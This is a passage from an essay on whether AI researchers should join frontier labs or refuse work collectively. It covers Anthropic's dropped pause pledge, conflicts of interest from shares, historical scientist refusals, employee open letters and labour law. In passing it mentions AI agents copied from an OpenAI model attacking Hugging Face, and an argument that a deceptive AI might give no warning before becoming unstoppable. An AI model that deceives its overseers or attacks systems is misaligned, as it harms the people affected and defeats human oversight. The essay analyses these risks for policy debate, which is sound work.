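The philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. The obvious reply is that the first premise is false because safety measures might prevent failure altogether, but they would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people without safety measures and 10 million with them. If the measures prevent any failure with probability q, they reduce expected deaths only if (1 − q) × 10 million is less than 10,000, so q must exceed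 99.9%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can be that reliable, because they depend on fallible people and devices, and because preventing all harm takes precision that causing harm doesn't.

A better reply is that AI companies, unlike a climber who falls, keep going after a failure, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. So an early failure doesn't prevent a later one unless people learn enough from it. If nothing could be worse than everyone dying, the argument also stops applying once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because postponing the failure would give people more years of life.

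The puzzle is still a useful warning about one kind of safety work. Training that makes a model behave well until it is powerful enough to do enormous damage resembles the chalk. Monitoring that exposes small failures early and limits on what a model can reach have the opposite effect, and the limits work more like a net under the climber.

### Anthropic's pledge to halt

The careful-developer argument depends on the company staying careful even when that hurts its business. Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026, about three months after Carlsmith joined, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped this commitment. The company cited "heightened competition"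 and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

That defence has some merit. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said in an interview that he personally wouldn't tie a pause to a fixed level of capability. If a model showed signs of malice and could do unlimited harm, he wouldn't want to help build it. In a less clear case, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act or whether they would laugh and carry on. If the most careful company promised to stop alone, whatever the effect, it could fall behind and achieve nothing.

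But the same reasoning could justify dropping almost any safeguard that rivals don't share. Each time Anthropic drops one, it becomes more like the companies it is supposed to improve on, and the case for helping it stay ahead weakens. Carlsmith had anticipated this problem and was wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on the company acting at great cost to its business.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with risk reports, external reviews and a roadmap of safety goals. The company has met at least one goal early. It planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method for defeating its own chemical and biological weapons filters that would match all the participants in its bug-bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. This work is useful, but a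 company could meet every goal on its roadmap without knowing whether its next model was safe to train.

Rogero had predicted that if Anthropic's safety researchers advised against training a model, the company couldn't afford to hold off for long. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November 2026 is too short to refute him. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said it was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently didn't mind a six-week delay, but one morning's trading can't show what a year's pause would cost.

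Many outsiders no longer trust Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the company first sold shares to the public, declares that it "is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and its newsletter reports that more than 1,000 people have signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic (2026) announced on its website. The signatories can't all object to Anthropic for the same reason, since they include Nate Soares, the president of Rogero's institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI development to go faster.

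### Shares and other sources of bias

Employees who own shares can lose money by recommending caution. Suppose someone holds $5 million in Anthropic stock and thinks a year's pause would halve its price. If their advice has a 1% chance of deciding the matter, recommending the pause costs them an expected $25,000. A chief executive with the same shares and the final say would lose $2.5 million by choosing the pause, and chief executives usually own far more. So the conflict of interest is worst among the people with the most influence, as Carlsmith observes.

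A critic asked Carlsmith why someone whose work bears on a model's safety should stand to lose a fortune if the model turned out to be unsafe. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he planned to accept the shares for now. He wanted to be able to donate money, and he also valued financial security, help for his family and the freedom to choose later work. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could afford both to leave and to lose money on the shares, and he might give them up later.

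Another Anthropic employee said that owning shares hardly affected their judgement, and that they worried more about the influence of their social circle and of having a stable, prestigious job. A reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both points are reasonable, and the second also applies to the company's critics. Someone whose friends and employer all oppose AI companies would find it awkward to conclude that one of those companies does more good than harm, though they would rarely have millions of dollars at stake.

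Owning shares in an AI company can make a person's warning about AI more credible, because they are speaking against their own financial interest. This probably works better among colleagues than in public, where many people assume that talk of extinction is good for business.

### What insiders have changed

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for OpenAI staff, says there are dozens of examples of current and former employees of frontier companies using their influence to shape AI's future. It gives three from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Two of the three examples are of influence after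 leaving, so they support working at a frontier company for a time more than they support staying.

Public pressure has often mattered as well. OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and stopped in May 2024 only after an outcry. Nobody can observe which decisions would have gone worse without a cautious employee involved, so any list of visible successes probably understates what insiders achieve. It would also leave out the people who joined to improve safety and ended up mainly helping to build stronger models.

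80,000 Hours concludes that the choice is "complicated" and depends on the job. It recommends considering roles in technical safety, governance and information security. Information security reduces risk by protecting models from theft, without making them more capable. 80,000 Hours generally advises against work whose main effects include speeding up progress towards transformative AI. Job titles are a poor guide to whether a role reduces risk. One critic found IT support and product-engineering posts at OpenAI and Anthropic in the AI safety section of the 80,000 Hours job board.

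The organisation also warns that high pay makes these jobs hard to leave, and advises people who take them to keep checking whether the work is harmful and to be willing to quit. Employees who can live comfortably without their company shares will find it easier to do both.

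## When many refuse together

A company can replace one engineer much more easily than five hundred. In the worked example of a lab with 2,000 researchers, one person's refusal delayed the lab by about 50 minutes a year. If 500 researchers refused and the lab could replace them just as easily, it would fall behind by about 17 days a year. But replacing 500 would almost certainly be harder, because few people know how to train frontier models. If the lab could replace none of them, it would lose a quarter of its researchers and fall about three months behind.

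If enough people refuse together, they might also make an employer or a government change its plans. Scientists and engineers have tried this since the 1940s, with mixed results.

### Refusals by scientists, 1944 to 1985

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the atomic bomb project at the end of 1944. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he quit after learning that the Germans had given up. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled agreeing not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving, so his example couldn't have persuaded any of them to follow. The project tested its first bomb about seven months after he left. Rotblat had more influence later through the Pugwash conferences on arms control, with which he shared the 1995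 Nobel Peace Prize.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, refused publicly. An engineer working on guided missiles had asked him for a copy of a report Wiener had written for the US government during the Second World War. Wiener declined in a letter, which *The Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947 under the title *A Scientist Rebels*. He added that he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Missile research continued. Wiener pointed out that the engineer could ask the government for the report, so he was withholding very little.

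In 1985 the software expert David Parnas joined a panel advising on the computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He resigned within weeks, giving up $1,000 a day, and explained in a set of short essays that the software would have to work the first time, in the middle of a nuclear war, and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions. In December the remaining members reported that the software was feasible if the system had the right design.

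By 1986 thousands of academics, including more than half the professors in America's twenty leading physics departments, had joined Parnas and pledged to refuse the programme's money. The government still spent roughly $30 billion on it by 1993. Most of the money went to defence companies and government laboratories, so the programme could continue without the professors.

Biologists had done much better a decade earlier. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some of them worried about creating bacteria that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 150 people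 met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grants.

The pause lasted about seven months, and the biologists gave up little because they could work on other things. Most of the dangers they feared also turned out to be smaller than they had thought, which made the pause easier to end. Nobody knew this in 1974, so it doesn't make the pause a mistake.

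### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. By April about 3,000 of them had signed a letter of protest, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), and about a dozen resigned. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* gives a higher figure in its title. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a large military cloud-computing contract.

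The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. Google deleted its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC reporting, the contract allows "any lawful government purpose", though it says the AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A former Google DeepMind researcher told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did.

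Staff resisted this time too. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, lobbied senior colleagues against the deal and drafted limits for government contracts, as he describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Google signed anyway. A Google director left in June over the military contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Two more DeepMind researchers quit in October, including Sofia Liguori, who had been using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with the researchers who quit over a possible AI apocalypse, because she objected to what Google was already doing.

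Google never had to replace all these people at once, because they left months apart. The Pentagon also had more choice than in 2018. On 1 May it announced similar agreements with eight companies, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), so a refusal by Google's staff would have left it with seven.

### What the effective refusals had in common

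The genetic engineering pause, the Maven campaign and a smaller boycott in April 2018 each changed what an organisation or a field did. In the boycott, according to Belfield, 50 researchers promised to stop working with KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because one of its centres was collaborating with an arms company. KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

| Refusal | People | Hard to do without? | Agreed on one act to stop? | Effect |
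|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944 | 1 | No | No | None |
| Missile research, 1947 | 1 | No | No | None |
| Genetic engineering, 1974 | 11, then the whole field | Yes | Yes | Pause, then safety rules |
| Missile-defence panel, 1985 | 1 | No | No | None on the programme |
| Missile-defence pledge, 1986 | Thousands | No | Yes | Little |
| KAIST, 2018 | 50 | Yes | Yes | Promise not to build the weapons |
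| Project Maven, 2018 | 3,000–4,000 | Yes | Yes | Google withdrew, but returned to military work |

The successful groups were hard to replace, and they asked for something that everyone could recognise when it happened. Numbers alone did not decide the outcome, since 50 people persuaded KAIST and thousands failed to stop missile defence. Belfield explains the Google campaign in similar terms, arguing that workers have bargaining power when their employer loses more from a dispute than they do. In 2018, companies were competing for a small number of AI specialists. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet".

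Seven well-known cases can't prove much, especially because people forget most refusals that fail. The successful groups also asked for little. Google could drop Maven and KAIST could rule out one kind of weapon without much loss, but a frontier company that stopped training stronger models would be giving up its main business. Chappidi and Singh (2026) found in *To Build or Not to Build?* that organisations abandon AI projects for many reasons, often unrelated to ethics, including cost, poor performance and legal risk. A refusal is therefore more likely to work against a project that managers already doubt.

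### Would AI researchers refuse?

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of people who had published at two leading AI conferences. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

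Those figures probably overstate what people would do. Only 17% of the 3,030 researchers replied, and those who did were more likely to work at universities, where such decisions rarely arise. Threatening to resign is also much easier than resigning. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall.

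The survey also provides little evidence about refusal to build advanced AI. Someone who would quit over a weapon that chooses its own targets may be happy to train a stronger general model, because a weapon's harm is intended and much easier to picture.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest joint statement by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It warns that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, including technical methods and rules.

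Reports give different numbers of signatures for *Pacing the Frontier* because people kept adding their names. A copy akrolsmir (2026) made on the first day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The letter's site showed 1,171 the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August.

| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
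| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz quotes these shares in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. They also count all staff, from salespeople to scientists, so the share among senior researchers was probably much higher.

The signatories did not pledge in the letter to stop working, nor did they ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". Some of them may want more than the letter requests. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

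Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei signed it. Their support helps persuade a government but puts no pressure on the companies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter far too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was 2–20% or above 90%, the authorities would close it at once. Its engineers, he said, would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

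### Who stops first?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. If that is right, promises to stop won't work without enforcement. Companies that really fear human extinction may instead be in an assurance game, in which each side would rather stop as long as the other does. They might keep racing only because neither trusts the other to stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge could be enough to end the race in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

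An earlier letter tested this idea. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The letter said the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The number of signatories later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. By then the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Google and OpenAI both made deals with the Pentagon. The signatories had learned that many others agreed with them, but they hadn't said what they would do if their employers gave in.

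Engineers could make a conditional pledge to stop a specific kind of work, such as training any model above an agreed size, once enough others had made the same pledge. A trusted organisation could keep the names secret until then, so nobody would risk a career by acting alone.

Suppose 100 people at a company can carry out its largest training runs, and the company needs at least 60 of them, so 41 refusals would stop the work. If each person independently has a 31% chance of refusing, the chance of reaching 41 is only about 2%. If each has a 45% chance, it is about 82%. A modest increase in willingness to refuse can therefore turn almost certain failure into probable success. Real colleagues influence one another, so very few refusals and very many are both likelier than they would be if people decided independently.

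A pledge at only one company could let a less careful rival take the lead, so it would work best if it covered every frontier company. Neither Jacob Coxon's appeal to colleagues nor the two letters included such a pledge.

### Would researchers in other countries follow?

Scientists in different countries joined the genetic engineering pause without a treaty. But the field was small, its members knew each other, and no government thought that gene splicing would decide who dominated the world. American companies and officials now fear that China will take the lead in AI if the United States slows down on its own.

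There is very little evidence of what Chinese researchers would do. Zhang and colleagues found broadly similar opposition to autonomous weapons among people educated in different countries, but very few of their respondents worked in China. Chinese law bans independent trade unions, and organising a refusal there could be dangerous.

An American refusal might slow Chinese companies somewhat even if nobody in China joined it. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Developers who rely on this would have less to copy if the strongest American models stopped improving, but they would still have their own researchers, so the effect would probably be a delay. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggests that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, so an American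 refusal might achieve most by pushing Washington to negotiate one.

### AI that replaces the people who refuse

Belfield expected AI researchers to lose bargaining power if universities trained many more of them. AI itself now looks like a bigger threat to that power. If people do all of a lab's research and a quarter of them refuse, the lab loses 25% of its research. If AI does 80% of the work, the lab loses 5% when a quarter refuse, or less if AI can take over some of what the refusers did.

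In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), supporters of a union at Google DeepMind say that employees should organise now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. Liguori adds that models such as Gemini and Claude need continuous maintenance, so their makers could not withstand a strike. She is probably right as long as people still have to check the code that AI writes.

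Engineers who wait for clearer proof of danger before refusing may wait too long. That proof is most likely to come from highly capable systems, which could also do the research without the engineers.

### Relying on labour movements

If AI researchers can't or won't stop the work, other workers might. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over lost jobs to win an international ban on research into the most powerful AI. Three philosophers had earlier argued that people should let AI accidents happen and use them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred offer their proposal as an alternative. They doubt that it is permissible to allow serious accidents for such an uncertain gain, and they argue that a deceptive AI system might give no warning before it was too strong to stop.

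Job losses would be harder to dismiss as a technical fault. Unions already have members in many countries and experience of making governments listen, and small businesses facing ruin might join them. But the shock has to be fast because, in the paper's words, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." If AI displaces people gradually, they may blame themselves for not learning new skills, and governments can calm them with small concessions. So the proposal might mean speeding up automation and opposing measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a basic income.

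They concede that this is "ethically dubious". It may be wrong to cause or even allow serious harm to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen. Such harm could also make catastrophe more likely, because skilled people without jobs might turn to terrorism, angry voters might choose authoritarian leaders, and instability could lead to war. They reply that most people already consider it permissible to harm workers through automation, since it benefits nearly everyone in the long run.

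The strategy would deliberately withhold help from the people automation displaces so that they suffer enough to protest. That doesn't fit the defence that automation may be permissible when its benefits eventually reach those people. The strategy also depends on secrecy. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that some activists would have to speed up automation while others organised its victims, and that the strategy could defeat itself if the public found out.

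Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before it takes many jobs. Proponents reply that investors will stop paying for stronger models unless earlier ones make money, so widespread automation should come first. Yet most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had never sold. The idea would be more defensible if worried engineers supported unions that are already trying to protect jobs, without making anyone's situation worse.

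### What the law protects

Current law gives some protection to employees who report a danger but very little to those who refuse lawful work because of one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to punish employees for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a pretraining researcher may not be protected. An older California law protects any employee who refuses to break the law, but it doesn't cover refusing to train a frontier model, because that work is legal.

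US federal safety rules let people refuse a task that puts them in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but not one that might endanger everyone in five years. Labour law protects employees who act together over pay and conditions, but usually not those who object to what their employer makes. Religious objectors have a stronger claim. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that Indiana could not deny unemployment benefits to a Jehovah's Witness who had quit a foundry rather than make tank turrets. That precedent would be hard to use for an engineer who objects because of an estimated 10% chance of extinction rather than a religious belief.

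British law goes a little further, protecting workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, and employees who take appropriate steps to protect other people from a danger they reasonably believe to be "serious and imminent". In 1999 an appeal tribunal accepted that the second protection could cover a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. A DeepMind engineer could try the same argument, but would have to convince a tribunal that the danger from an unfinished model was imminent.

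Contracts can also stop people from explaining why they left. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation and said confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Liguori's contract forbade her to criticise DeepMind for the rest of her life. She criticised it anyway, and Google backed down over silencing former staff, as Breese (2026) reports in *‘Nice face of the devil’*.

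A union contract could give workers a right that the law doesn't, to refuse projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind's organisers want that right, especially for technology that would let armies automate killing. In May 2026 they launched a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier AI company, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). The company declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks, according to Alliance News's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November two unions asked a government committee to order a ballot, which would cover about 1,000 staff according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) and 1,200 according to Steinhorn.

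Winning union recognition might not give staff the right to refuse work. DeepMind argues that staff can bargain only over matters such as pay, hours and holiday, and British law doesn't force an employer to negotiate about anything else once a union wins recognition this way, so the organisers would have to get the rest through pressure. They have discussed "research strikes" that would halt work on Gemini, according to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*. But British law protects strikes only if they are mainly about employment matters, so a strike mainly over a military contract or the next training run could leave the strikers and their unions without legal protection.
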